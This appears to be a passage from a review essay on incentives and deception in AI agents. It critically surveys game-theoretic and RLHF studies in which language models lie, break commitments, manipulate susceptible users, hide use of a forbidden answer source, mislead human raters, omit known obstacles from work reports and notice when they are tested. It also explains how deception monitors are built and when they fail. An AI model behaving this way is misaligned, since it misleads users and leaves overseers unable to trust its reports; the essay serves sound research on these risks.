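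In one test, two agents each made a choice and earned their own reward, but only one could see whether the state was "left" or "right". A sender that chooses messages for reward can't learn which symbol to send if every symbol earns it the same reward. Yoshida and Taniguchi report that their agents outperformed agents of this kind, and learned to communicate effectively even when doing so brought the sender no direct benefit.

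They assume that the agents aren't in direct competition. If they were, an agent trained this way would keep describing what it sees to a rival that uses the information against it, as the exploited senders on the circle did, and its owner would want to retrain it. The method therefore suits a designer who controls every agent, or owners who can hold one another to the same training. Reward still controls what the agents do, so an agent that profits from others' ignorance could learn not to look at whatever it would otherwise report.

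### Penalizing the false belief

Language models already know a language, so a designer can penalize what their messages lead others to believe. Abdulhai and colleagues turned belief misalignment, their measure of deception, into a training signal for their house-selling model. They score each conversation by how far it moves the buyer's beliefs from the truth:

(distance from the truth at the end − distance at the start) / number of seller's messages

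A second language model estimates the buyer's beliefs. Because the score covers the whole conversation, it penalizes a series of accurate remarks that together mislead the buyer. A seller that says nothing useful leaves the distance between the buyer's beliefs and the truth unchanged, while one that corrects the buyer's mistakes reduces it.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 9,700 pairs of dialogues and tested it on 2,400 others. The table shows the model's success at the seller's task and its misalignment score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

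| Version of the model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Before any further training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of a filtered set of dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, trained for task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, trained for task reward and low misalignment | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, trained for low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

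KTO and PPO are two training methods. The version trained with PPO showed 77.6% less misalignment than the instruction-tuned model. Asking a model to be honest was much less dependable. A larger Llama model told to be truthful scored 0.75, worse than any version in the table.

Abdulhai and colleagues write that the reduction came without a significant sacrifice in performance, but task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. Honesty may not be the cause, because the KTO version trained only for task reward also fell to 0.40. This suggests that something in the training hurt performance whatever its goal. Imitating filtered dialogues halved misalignment compared with the instruction-tuned model, with almost no loss of task reward, so it may be the better choice where some deception is tolerable.

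The experiment covered only the house-selling task, and its weak point is its reliance on a model to estimate the buyer's beliefs. The seller is trained on those estimates, so if they miss some kinds of misleading talk, training won't discourage that talk and may even encourage it. The measure had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings in a sample of 60 dialogues, but the correlation may be lower for a seller that has trained against the measure. New human ratings of that seller's conversations would show whether it is.

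## Honesty and payoffs among language-model agents

Like Facebook's negotiating agents, today's language models start with words that already have meanings. Their developers have also usually trained them to give answers that people rate as honest, which may reward being honest or only seeming honest.

Most experiments with these models also leave out the trial-and-error learning that led the seller to lie. A language model usually reads about the payoffs in its prompt, and its weights stay the same whatever it earns. If it lies more when lying earns a higher payoff, it must be reasoning about the payoffs or following patterns from its earlier training. The bargaining models trained on profit were an exception. Another is *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), which repeatedly retrained both the travelers in a simulated New York and the agents that tried to divert them past billboards. The travelers learned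 to be somewhat selective about whom they trusted but remained highly vulnerable to persuasion.

Whether incentives predict deception in untrained agents is an open question. They predicted it poorly in the Crawford-Sobel game, where Hasani Balyani and colleagues' models revealed far more than the most informative equilibrium allows.

### Lying when it can help

In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) preregistered their predictions and tested eight models, all released by 2024. Each model privately chose option A or B and wrote a free message to another player, who then also chose. A trial counted as deceptive if the message indicated one option when the model had picked the other.

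The experiment varied how useful a lie could be. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a false message can win the game. In Stag Hunt, both players do best by choosing A together, but B is the safe choice. In a third game, every outcome has a payoff of zero. In another version of Matching Pennies, the recipient chooses before the message arrives, so a lie can't change the outcome. The table gives the number of deceptive trials out of 144.

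| Model | Matching Pennies | Stag Hunt | All payoffs zero | Message too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus | 32 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 41 | 31 | 10 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41 | 34 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71 | 61 | 32 | 25 |

The five models that lied most in Matching Pennies all lied significantly less when the payoffs were zero or the message came too late. This is good evidence that incentives matter, because the prompts differed only slightly and didn't mention deception.

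Stag Hunt fits less well, because the players' interests largely agree there, yet only Claude Opus lied significantly less than in Matching Pennies. In 164 of the 172 deceptive trials, the model announced A and played B. Taylor and Bergen suggest that the models were protecting themselves. Playing B does protect them, but if its payoff is the same whatever the partner does, announcing A gained them nothing and could have hurt a partner that believed it.

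When the game was played three times, six models lied significantly less in the third game than in the first, even though lying should be safest in the last game, when the partner has no later chance to retaliate. Deceptive trials fell from 72 to 30 for Llama 3 70B and from 24 to 1 for Claude Opus.

The researchers also asked whether models that reason better lie more selectively. Across seven models, mathematics scores had a correlation of 0.81 with how much more the models lied in Matching Pennies than in Stag Hunt. Two similar comparisons showed no significant correlation, so the evidence for a link is weak.

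### Promises in repeated games

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested newer models in groups of five over ten rounds. In each round, the agents wrote private plans, publicly announced in turn what they would do, and then privately chose their actions. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. These ratings went into the next round's prompt.

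An agent broke a commitment if its action differed from its announcement. The researchers called the breach premeditated if the action in the agent's private plan already differed from the one it announced. The table shows how often agents broke commitments in single-model groups, with the premeditated share of breaches in brackets.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
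| Diner's Dilemma: splitting a restaurant bill | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol: a bar that is fun only if under half go | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: someone must bear a cost | 29% (5%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons: a lake that can be overfished | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Public Goods: paying into a shared pool | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
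| Weakest Link: reward set by the lowest effort | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. As an account based on incentives would predict, the average rate of dishonesty across the three models was lowest in Weakest Link, where everyone does best if all five players make the maximum effort.

However, a broken commitment doesn't always deceive anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gets 5 more in enjoyment and pays only 1.20 more, so each gains by ordering it. But if everyone orders it, each diner nets 2, compared with 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish.

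The GPT agents kept announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. They rated one another's trustworthiness at about 1.2 out of 5, and each earned exactly 2. By then, none of them believed the false announcements. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and they earned 2.99 on average. They therefore broke their commitments at the highest rate in this game while achieving nearly the best outcome for the group.

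Other groups became honest without becoming generous. In the Public Goods game, GPT agents broke 97% of their commitments in the first round and 5% in the last, when they contributed almost nothing and announced that they would. Payoffs don't explain this change, because a true announcement earns no more than a false one once nobody acts on announcements. The agents may have reverted to a trained habit of accuracy or responded to the trust ratings in their prompts.

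The high rates of premeditation depend partly on the planning stage, in which the agent had to state what it would do and, separately, what it would say in public. It then saw its own plan in later prompts. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran one-round versions of the same games without that stage and assigned the models their announcements. Nine models departed from their assigned announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, mostly without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. "Lying" is a strong word for this, since the models had not chosen to make the promises.

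### Was Llama deceived?

In mixed groups, one model sometimes did much better than another. A single Llama agent dining with four GPT agents averaged a payoff of 0.82 per round, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. Shi and colleagues suggest that this happened because Llama treated announcements as commitments and cooperated, while the other models treated them as cheap talk.

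This could explain Llama's losses to the GPT agents, which broke 79% of their commitments, but not its larger losses to the Claude agents, which broke only 14%. The payoffs imply that the Claude agents almost always ordered the expensive dish, so in most rounds they must have announced it truthfully. Llama still ordered the cheap dish about half the time, so much of its loss probably came from its own willingness to cooperate. Running the game without announcements would show how much harm the messages did.

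### When aligned agents seem to deceive most

In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (ICML 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues removed the payoff table and the compulsory announcements. Shi's master's thesis, *The Structure of Deception* (2026), describes the experiment in detail.

Four agents, all running GPT-5.4, gathered food, water and gold in four regions and supplied a shared settlement for ten rounds. Each could see only its own region. In each round it could send one public and one private message, or stay silent. The aligned agents' goal was to keep the settlement alive, while the competitive agents' goal was to end with the most resources. A mixed group contained two aligned agents, one competitive agent and one whose goal was to visit every region.

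If conflicting goals drive deception, the aligned groups should have been the most honest. They had the highest rate instead.

| Group | Messages sent | Classed as deceptive | Rate per message | Rate per agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 1,724 | 465 | 28.65% | 23.25% |
| Mixed | 1,480 | 284 | 19.31% | 14.20% |
| Competitive | 830 | 159 | 21.65% | 7.95% |

The per-message rates leave out messages that couldn't be checked, so they are slightly higher than the counts imply.

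The findings depend heavily on what counted as deceptive. A program compared each report with a log of what the sender had personally seen. Suppose one agent finds five gold in the mines and tells a second, which has never been there. If the second agent passes this on, the program labels its report a fabrication even though it is true. Shi chose this rule to measure whether agents misrepresent their own observations. But accurate relayed reports lead receivers toward the truth, and agents that want to keep the group informed have the most reason to send them.

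The written rules also treat "found" as a claim that a discovery event occurred, so an agent that wrote "found 1 food here" about food that had been there from the start could be marked as fabricating.

Labeling errors probably don't explain all the messages counted as fabrications. In one example from the same simulation, an agent using a smaller model reported three units of water in a forest that had none. In the first round, before the aligned agents had received any reports to relay, about 15% of their messages counted as fabrications.

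Aligned agents also had more opportunities to say something false, because they sent 2.1 times as many messages as competitive ones. The last column of the table gives the rate of deception across all rounds, with silence counted as honest. By that measure, aligned agents deceived 2.9 times as often as competitive ones. Where an agent started also mattered.

| Starting region | Aligned groups | Competitive groups |
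|---|---|---|
| Forest (food) | 18% | 20% |
| River (food and water) | 23% | 16% |
| Plains (empty) | 38% | 25% |
| Mines (gold only) | 39% | 28% |

Aligned agents that started without food or water nearby had about twice the deception rate of those that started in the forest, although both groups had the same goal. The agents without nearby food or water may have had less to report from their own observations, and so relayed or invented more. Agents also acted in a fixed order, which may have contributed to the difference.

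The private plans offer little support for a third possibility, that the incentive account fails and shared goals make these models deceive more. Only 4.75% of the aligned agents' rounds counted as premeditated deception, compared with 20.10% as impulsive deception. Shi suggests that the models may produce plausible details when they haven't seen the facts. Such a false report is unreliable, but it is deceptive in the sense used for trained agents only if the sender benefits from misleading someone. The aligned agents also had some competing interests, since every agent's prompt said that survivors would be ranked by personal gold.

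Incentives did predict who would withhold information. Competitive agents sent half as many messages as aligned ones, and 24.65% of their rounds counted as premeditated deception. In 93% of those rounds they sent no deceptive message and mostly withheld information, much as the evolved robots stopped lighting up near food. Milkowski and Weninger's impostors also were vague more often than they lied outright.

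The 28.65% figure is therefore weak evidence against the incentive account of deception, but it suggests that a shared goal isn't enough to make a language model's reports reliable. Researchers could test this by checking each message against both the actual state and what the sender had heard from others. Shi accepts that comparing messages with the actual state would lower the fabrication rates.

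### How much the prompt matters

According to the ICML paper, none of its prompts referred to deception or strategy. But the prompt printed in Shi's thesis asks each agent for "your strategy, including what you will/won't share". This invites agents to plan to withhold information, and most of the premeditated deception took that form. Every group received the same request, so it can't by itself explain the differences between groups, but it may have made planned withholding more common in all of them.

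The other experiments also pushed the models toward self-interest. The prompts in *When Agents Lie* described a "strategic game" and told agents to maximize their outcome. Taylor and Bergen call their models' deception spontaneous because nobody asked for it, but they told the models twice to earn as many points as possible for themselves.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as changes in payoffs. Taylor and Bergen had models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When options A and B were renamed "cooperate" and "defect", deceptive trials rose from 39 to 91 for GPT-4 Turbo and from 43 to 102 for Claude Opus, though the payoffs were identical. In Matching Pennies, a reminder that lying is morally wrong reduced deceptive trials from 23 to zero for GPT-4 Turbo, but only from 71 to 58 for Llama 3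 70B.

Permission to lie also affects how often agents send false messages. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents announced their next move in a game about sustainability, and 44% of the announcements turned out false. Explicit permission to lie raised this to 65%. The agents' intentions were not recorded, so some of the false announcements may have been honest changes of plan. Ying and colleagues found that permission made bidders lie more but did not win them more contracts, so the extra lies were a response to the wording rather than to any advantage from lying.

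### Language models as judges

Taylor and Bergen asked judges only which option each message claimed the sender had chosen, and compared the answer with the recorded choice. GPT-4o mini and a person who didn't know the experimental condition each labeled the messages. The two disagreed on 582 of 5,760 trials, and a second person helped settle those cases.

Judging intent is much harder. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, GPT-5.1 was the only rater of how aware the models were of breaking a promise in 20,428 cases. It could see only the models' written reasoning, and a model may take a promise into account without mentioning it. The private plans in *When Agents Lie* have the same weakness, and Shi and colleagues describe their results as self-reported premeditation.

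In the settlement experiment, GPT-5.4 judged whether plans written by other copies of GPT-5.4 showed an intention to deceive. The judge received the program's labels but not the facts behind them. If an agent planned to cooperate and relayed a true report that the program had labeled a fabrication, the judge's instructions required it to call the round impulsive deception. Labeling errors could therefore be counted as evidence that aligned agents deceive without planning to. Shi estimates from a manual review that fewer than 5% of the judge's findings of premeditation were false, but does not estimate how many cases the judge missed.

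The results also changed with the method of classification. Another table in Shi's thesis, apparently from before a revision of the classifier, gives deception rates of 32% for aligned groups, 22% for mixed groups and 18% for competitive groups. Aligned groups also have the highest rate in the main results, but there competitive groups rank above mixed groups. The share of competitive agents' rounds counted as premeditated is 42% in that table and 25% in the main results.

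*LH-DECEPTION* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a separate model to audit long work assignments in which one agent did the tasks and another supervised. Across 11 models, the auditor found more deception when events put the working agent under pressure. Fabrications also became more common late in the settlement experiment, as supplies ran down. Together, these results make an effect of pressure more plausible, but in both cases it would help to have people check whether the messages were false and whether the sender had any reason to mislead.

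## What simple games imply about deception by advanced AI

The argument from small games to advanced AI has three premises:

1. An agent that earns reward for an outcome its receiver wouldn't choose can come to send misleading messages, even if nobody tells it to deceive.
2. Developers train advanced systems partly on ratings from people or from other models, and these raters don't see everything the system did.
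3. Habits that earned reward in training persist when people use the system.

If all three premises are true, we should expect some deception to appear unless someone acts to prevent it, even if nobody wants it. The small games directly support only the premise about rewards. The other two need evidence from language models, and that evidence is newer and more disputed.

### Rewards and misleading messages

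The seller was never told to lie, but it learned to because each false "good" sold one more item. Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent likewise learned to send false maps from its own score alone. These results support the premise that reward can teach an agent to deceive, but not that it always will. Many agents with a reason to mislead did something else. The self-interested negotiators stopped talking, and the evolved robots mostly hid the food. A reward can also be too crude to teach much, as Zhang and colleagues found with wins and losses in hidden-role games.

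Misleading messages kept benefiting the sender only when the receiver kept acting on them, as the frozen teammates did. For advanced systems, we therefore need to know who the receiver is during training and how much it can find out.

### The rater as a receiver

Developers commonly finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and reinforcement learning favors answers with high predicted ratings. Suppose the model does a job the rater can't see, such as searching the web or repairing a program, and the rater scores its report. This is a sender-receiver game in which the state is what the model did, the message is its report, and the receiver's action is the score. The rater wants to give high scores only to good work, but the model is rewarded for any high score, just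 as the seller earned 1 from any sale.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, start from an inequality that Lang and colleagues had proved for this situation. Let J be the true value of an agent's behavior and Δ the error in its rating, so that the average rating is J + Δ. If training prefers behavior B to behavior A, which is truly better, then J(B) + Δ(B) must be at least J(A) + Δ(A). Rearranging gives

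Δ(B) − Δ(A) ≥ J(A) − J(B)

Suppose one agent repairs 70% of the faults in a program and reports that the rest remain. Another repairs 50%, but its report leads the rater to believe it repaired 80%. The second agent gets the higher rating because the rater overrates it by 30 points, while its work is only 20 points worse. The inequality doesn't identify the cause of the rater's error. Raters might overrate an agent because they like long answers, even if the agent deceives no one.

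Li and colleagues then trained three small language models for task success alone. In one task, the agents answered questions by searching the web but had access to a forbidden source that contained the correct answers. The reward depended on the final result, so using the source carried no penalty. In another, a user questioned agents playing professionals who had a bad motive or a past mistake that only they knew about. A separate model scored the agents' replies.

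The table shows the agents before this training, after it, and after further training with a changed evaluation.

| Measure and model | Before | Trained for task success | Changed evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the forbidden source: Gemma-3-4B | 0.2% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Used the forbidden source: Qwen3-4B | 0.9% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Used the forbidden source: Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Used it and presented the result as ordinary search: Gemma-3-4B | 0.1% | 14.6% | 0% |
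| Used it and presented the result as ordinary search: Qwen3-4B | 0.1% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Used it and presented the result as ordinary search: Qwen3-8B | 0% | 5.2% | 0% |
| Deceived the user in role-play: Gemma-3-4B | 88.3% | 93.4% | 6.3% |
| Deceived the user in role-play: Qwen3-4B | 80.9% | 76.7% | 9.4% |
| Deceived the user in role-play: Qwen3-8B | 69.0% | 30.9% | 7.2% |

Li and colleagues write that training for task success "drives the deception rate to nearly 100% for all tasks". Their figures support this only for use of the forbidden source. Using that source breaks a rule, but it misleads the rater only if the rater believes the answer came from an honest search. The agents actively gave that impression in 5% to 15% of cases. In role-play, where the scenario gave the agents something to hide, deception was common from the start and fell in two of the three models.

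The changed evaluation works like the inspector who fined the seller. A monitor, which is another language model, reads the complete record of what the agent did and describes any deception it finds. A verifier checks that description against the record, and the agent loses reward if the verifier confirms it. The penalty must exceed what the agent gained by being overrated. The verifier may make mistakes, but its scores must be off by less than half the reward for a correct accusation. Otherwise the monitor could score more by making a false accusation than by correctly reporting no deception. When the researchers removed either of two verifier components, the verifier's errors exceeded this limit, and the agent went back to using the forbidden source for over 99% of questions.

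Honesty didn't make these agents worse at answering questions by permitted means. They succeeded 38% to 47% of the time after the changed evaluation, compared with 16% to 33% before any training. But the monitor had to keep learning, because deception fell at first under a fixed monitor's penalties and then rose again.

This is good evidence that what the rater can see of the work matters. It is weaker evidence about how often ordinary training rewards deception, because the researchers planted the forbidden source and no human rated anything during training. A monitor that can read every action is also hard to provide when a job runs for days.

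### Did models learn to mislead human evaluators?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the premise about raters with human participants. One model answered questions about a long story and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. After the models were trained with RLHF, 35 people with experience in reading and question answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Participants earned more money for correct judgments.

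| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs people accepted, before | After | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Questions: general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs: passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The outputs were correct hardly more often than before. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often, so the flawed reward seems to have been the cause.

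Researchers disagree about how flawed the training setup was in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model for the question task never saw the story. The model answering the questions saw only the beginning, which wasn't enough to find the answer for about 87% of questions. When they reran the original training, the resulting models chose the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions, so the choice itself had become babbling. Only the argument for the choice could still earn reward, and the reward model had no way to check it against the story.

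They then supplied the full story to both models, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. They did this for only one of the three settings in the table and didn't repeat the study with people. When they again shortened the story for one model and withheld it from the other, while keeping their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore doesn't fully explain the original result.

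Wen and colleagues told their critics that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check long documents either. That is true of some raters, but a developer would normally make sure that a model could find the answers it is supposed to learn. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, though it still illustrates what happens when the model can't find the answer and the evaluator can't check it. The programming result is less affected, since the cuts removed part of the problem in only about a third of cases.

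Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in deployed products that learned from users' reactions. They doubt that this applies as much to feedback from paid annotators. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) studied learning from users' reactions, and found that language models trained on simulated users' approval reliably learned to manipulate them. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognize those users and behaved properly with the rest, so the manipulation would hardly show in an average satisfaction score.

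These tests are consistent only with a narrower version of the premise, in which ratings reward misleading reports when the rater can't check the work and an honest report would score lower. Only the developers of current systems could measure how often both conditions hold in training.

### Does a learned habit carry over?

The most direct test of transfer comes from hidden-role games. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on three such games, first by having it imitate winning players and then by reinforcement learning on wins and losses. They then tested it on AI-LieDar, in which an assistant talks to people and has an incentive to conceal something unfavorable.

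Outright lies fell from 62% of these conversations before any training to 47% after the imitation stage and 31% after reinforcement learning. But during reinforcement learning, partial lies, which conceal or equivocate, rose from 27% to 45%. Together, the two kinds went from 74% to 76%, and truthful replies didn't change significantly. In the games, the model had shifted similarly, away from statements it knew to be false and toward accusing players it knew to be innocent. It seems to have carried over a preference for claims that are hard to refute.

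The comparison can't isolate the effect of rewarding deceit, because the same model also trained on the majority side, where it learned to share information and check claims. The researchers had no comparison model trained only in honest roles.

In the games, the model's skill at deceiving did not transfer to a new opponent. As a hidden player, it raised its win rate from 52% to 74% against its training opponent, but stayed at 37.5% against one it had never met. On the majority side, its win rate against the unfamiliar opponent did improve, from 41% to 57%. He and colleagues suggest that the model learned deception specific to its training opponent.

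Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests the opposite, because their models trained against automatic raters and then misled people. In the programming task, the automatic rater was only a pair of simple tests. If the result holds up, a habit learned from a crude rater can also mislead a more capable one, perhaps because the student raters also relied largely on simple tests.

A stronger test would track one kind of misleading report through three steps. Researchers would show that ratings had strengthened it during training, check whether the model also gave such reports to users who weren't raters, and see whether they disappeared in a copy trained with better-informed raters. None of these experiments does all three, and this is the weakest part of the argument.

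### Park and colleagues' survey

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), whose survey *AI Deception* disputed CICERO's honesty, generalize from examples like these. They define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They leave open whether AI systems literally have beliefs or goals, and ask whether we would call the same pattern of behavior deceptive in a person.

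Some of Park and colleagues' cases come from systems trained to win games. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, learned to send troops toward one place as a distraction while attacking another, and the poker program Pluribus bluffed people into folding. Other cases come from language models, including one in which GPT-4 got a person to solve an "I'm not a robot" test for it by claiming to have a vision impairment. The survey also includes chatbots that agree with whatever the user thinks, models that repeat popular misconceptions and models whose explanations don't match the real reasons for their answers. Park and colleagues argue from these cases that AI deception poses risks ranging from personalized fraud to systems that behave safely only during testing, and they want regulators to treat any system capable of deception as high-risk.

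This list is arguably too broad. A model that repeats a common myth is imitating its sources and doesn't obviously gain from the reader's mistake. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), treats behavior as deceptive only if it benefits the sender or could do so, and separates deception from hallucination, in which a model produces false content but gains nothing from the receiver's response. Bluffing and feinting do benefit the player, but they are encouraged under the rules of those games and the other players expect them.

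The game examples may also be weak evidence about other settings. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) rates the method behind Aitchison and colleagues' red soldier as having almost no validity outside its game, because it needs a short list of visible actions, a fixed group of players with definite roles, and opponents who reason about those roles in a particular way. It rates Solly, a program that bluffs effectively against elite human players, similarly. This is a sound objection to predicting particular behavior from these programs, but the three-premise argument requires only that the incentive recur in other settings.

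Chen, Fang and colleagues overstate the evidence in the other direction. They write that sufficiently capable systems with an incentive to deceive "inevitably" do so when circumstances trigger it, and that nobody can remove deception without damaging their intelligence. But Li and colleagues' agents, though small, became more honest and better at their permitted task at the same time.

### Objections

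Some people argue that toy agents can't deceive because they have no intentions. If deception requires intention, that may be right for a learner as simple as a pair of urns, but a buyer who trusts a false message loses the same amount either way. The objection is stronger when toy agents are used to predict how advanced AI will behave. An agent that merely repeats what worked will keep sending the same false message after it stops working, whereas an agent that reasons about beliefs can look for a new message. Results from simple learners may therefore understate what a capable liar could do.

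Receivers also adapt, and the selfish agent lost its advantage once its teammates resumed learning. Raters adapt less easily. The model that predicts ratings may stay fixed while the language model trains against it, and a person who never learns that a report was false has no reason to become more skeptical. Distrust can also do harm, because a receiver that can't always tell which warnings are false may ignore true ones.

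*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) puts four language models in front of four rooms. Three rooms hold food and one is a "death room". An agent scores 2 for having a food room to itself and 1 for sharing it with one other, and loses 1 in the death room. Only one agent knows which room is the death room. When the informed agent did warn the others honestly, they often challenged the warning, and those that challenged it entered the death room twice as often as those that didn't.

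The same experiment bears on the hope that language models, unlike the learners in small games, start with honest habits. If all four agents know about the death room, two can have a room each and the other two must share, for an average score of 1.5. If one agent goes to the death room, the other three can each score 2. The informed agent can therefore gain an average of half a point from another agent's ignorance, while the victim loses 2.5 points. The prompts didn't mention deception, but the informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of 392 runs across eight frontier models.

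| Informed model | Runs classed as deceptive | Most common behavior, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | Proposed the death room to another agent (90%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | Proposed the death room to another agent (82%) |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | Stayed silent or endorsed a plan that sent another agent there (69%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6% | – |

Casey and colleagues define deception broadly enough to include silence, so the 73% is higher than it would be under a stricter definition. But proposing the death room to someone is deceptive on almost any definition. Some models, but not all, evidently have honest habits, at least in a game with small stakes. The gap between 6% and 100% under the same payoffs is also hard to reconcile with the claim that deception is inevitable.

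Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models when all four agents were told that one of them knew the answer. A sender gains less from staying silent when silence looks suspicious, but the added sentence may also have reminded the models that they could share the answer. Telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal changed the behavior of only one model. In a separate open-weight model, one honesty intervention eliminated the deception and another reduced it to 6%.

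Researchers chose the payoffs in these games. They made the seller earn 1 from a bad sale, but they could have made it earn nothing. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise about raters, which concerns payoffs that developers create unintentionally. Developers can also change those payoffs, as Li and colleagues did with their monitor and Abdulhai and colleagues did by penalizing false beliefs, so "by default" does not mean that the outcome is fixed.

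The objection that most limits this conclusion is that a learned tactic is not a long-term plan. The seller's lie is rewarded in the same round, and the rating arrives at the end of the task. No agent in these experiments deceives people over months to gain power, as in the loss of control that Park and colleagues describe. Such a plan would require goals that extend beyond the task, and rewarding misleading reports doesn't by itself create them. The argument supports only the expectation that systems will sometimes overstate their work to whoever scores it. This could still matter a great deal if those people were checking whether a more dangerous system was safe.

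### Obstacles left out of reports

Developers now test for something close to this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, a safety report published in September 2026, has a section on deceptive interactions with users that includes one test on coding and another in which the search tool is broken. OpenAI described the model as better aligned than its predecessor and attributed this partly to changes in how it graded answers during reinforcement learning.

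According to the overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. The card has a section on this called "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is an obstacle that stops the work. Between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI had dropped a model because it didn't meet safety standards.

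Omitting an obstacle from a report fits the argument's prediction. Readers will assume there was no problem if the report mentions none, so the omission moves them toward a false belief. A rater who saw only the report might well score it above one that admitted a failure. But the overview doesn't say that ratings caused the omissions. The models might have learned to keep reports short, or to copy the confident tone of human ones. OpenAI could test whether ratings were the cause by training two copies of a model, one with graders who see only the report and one with graders who also see the obstacle.

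The tests may also understate the problem, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested.
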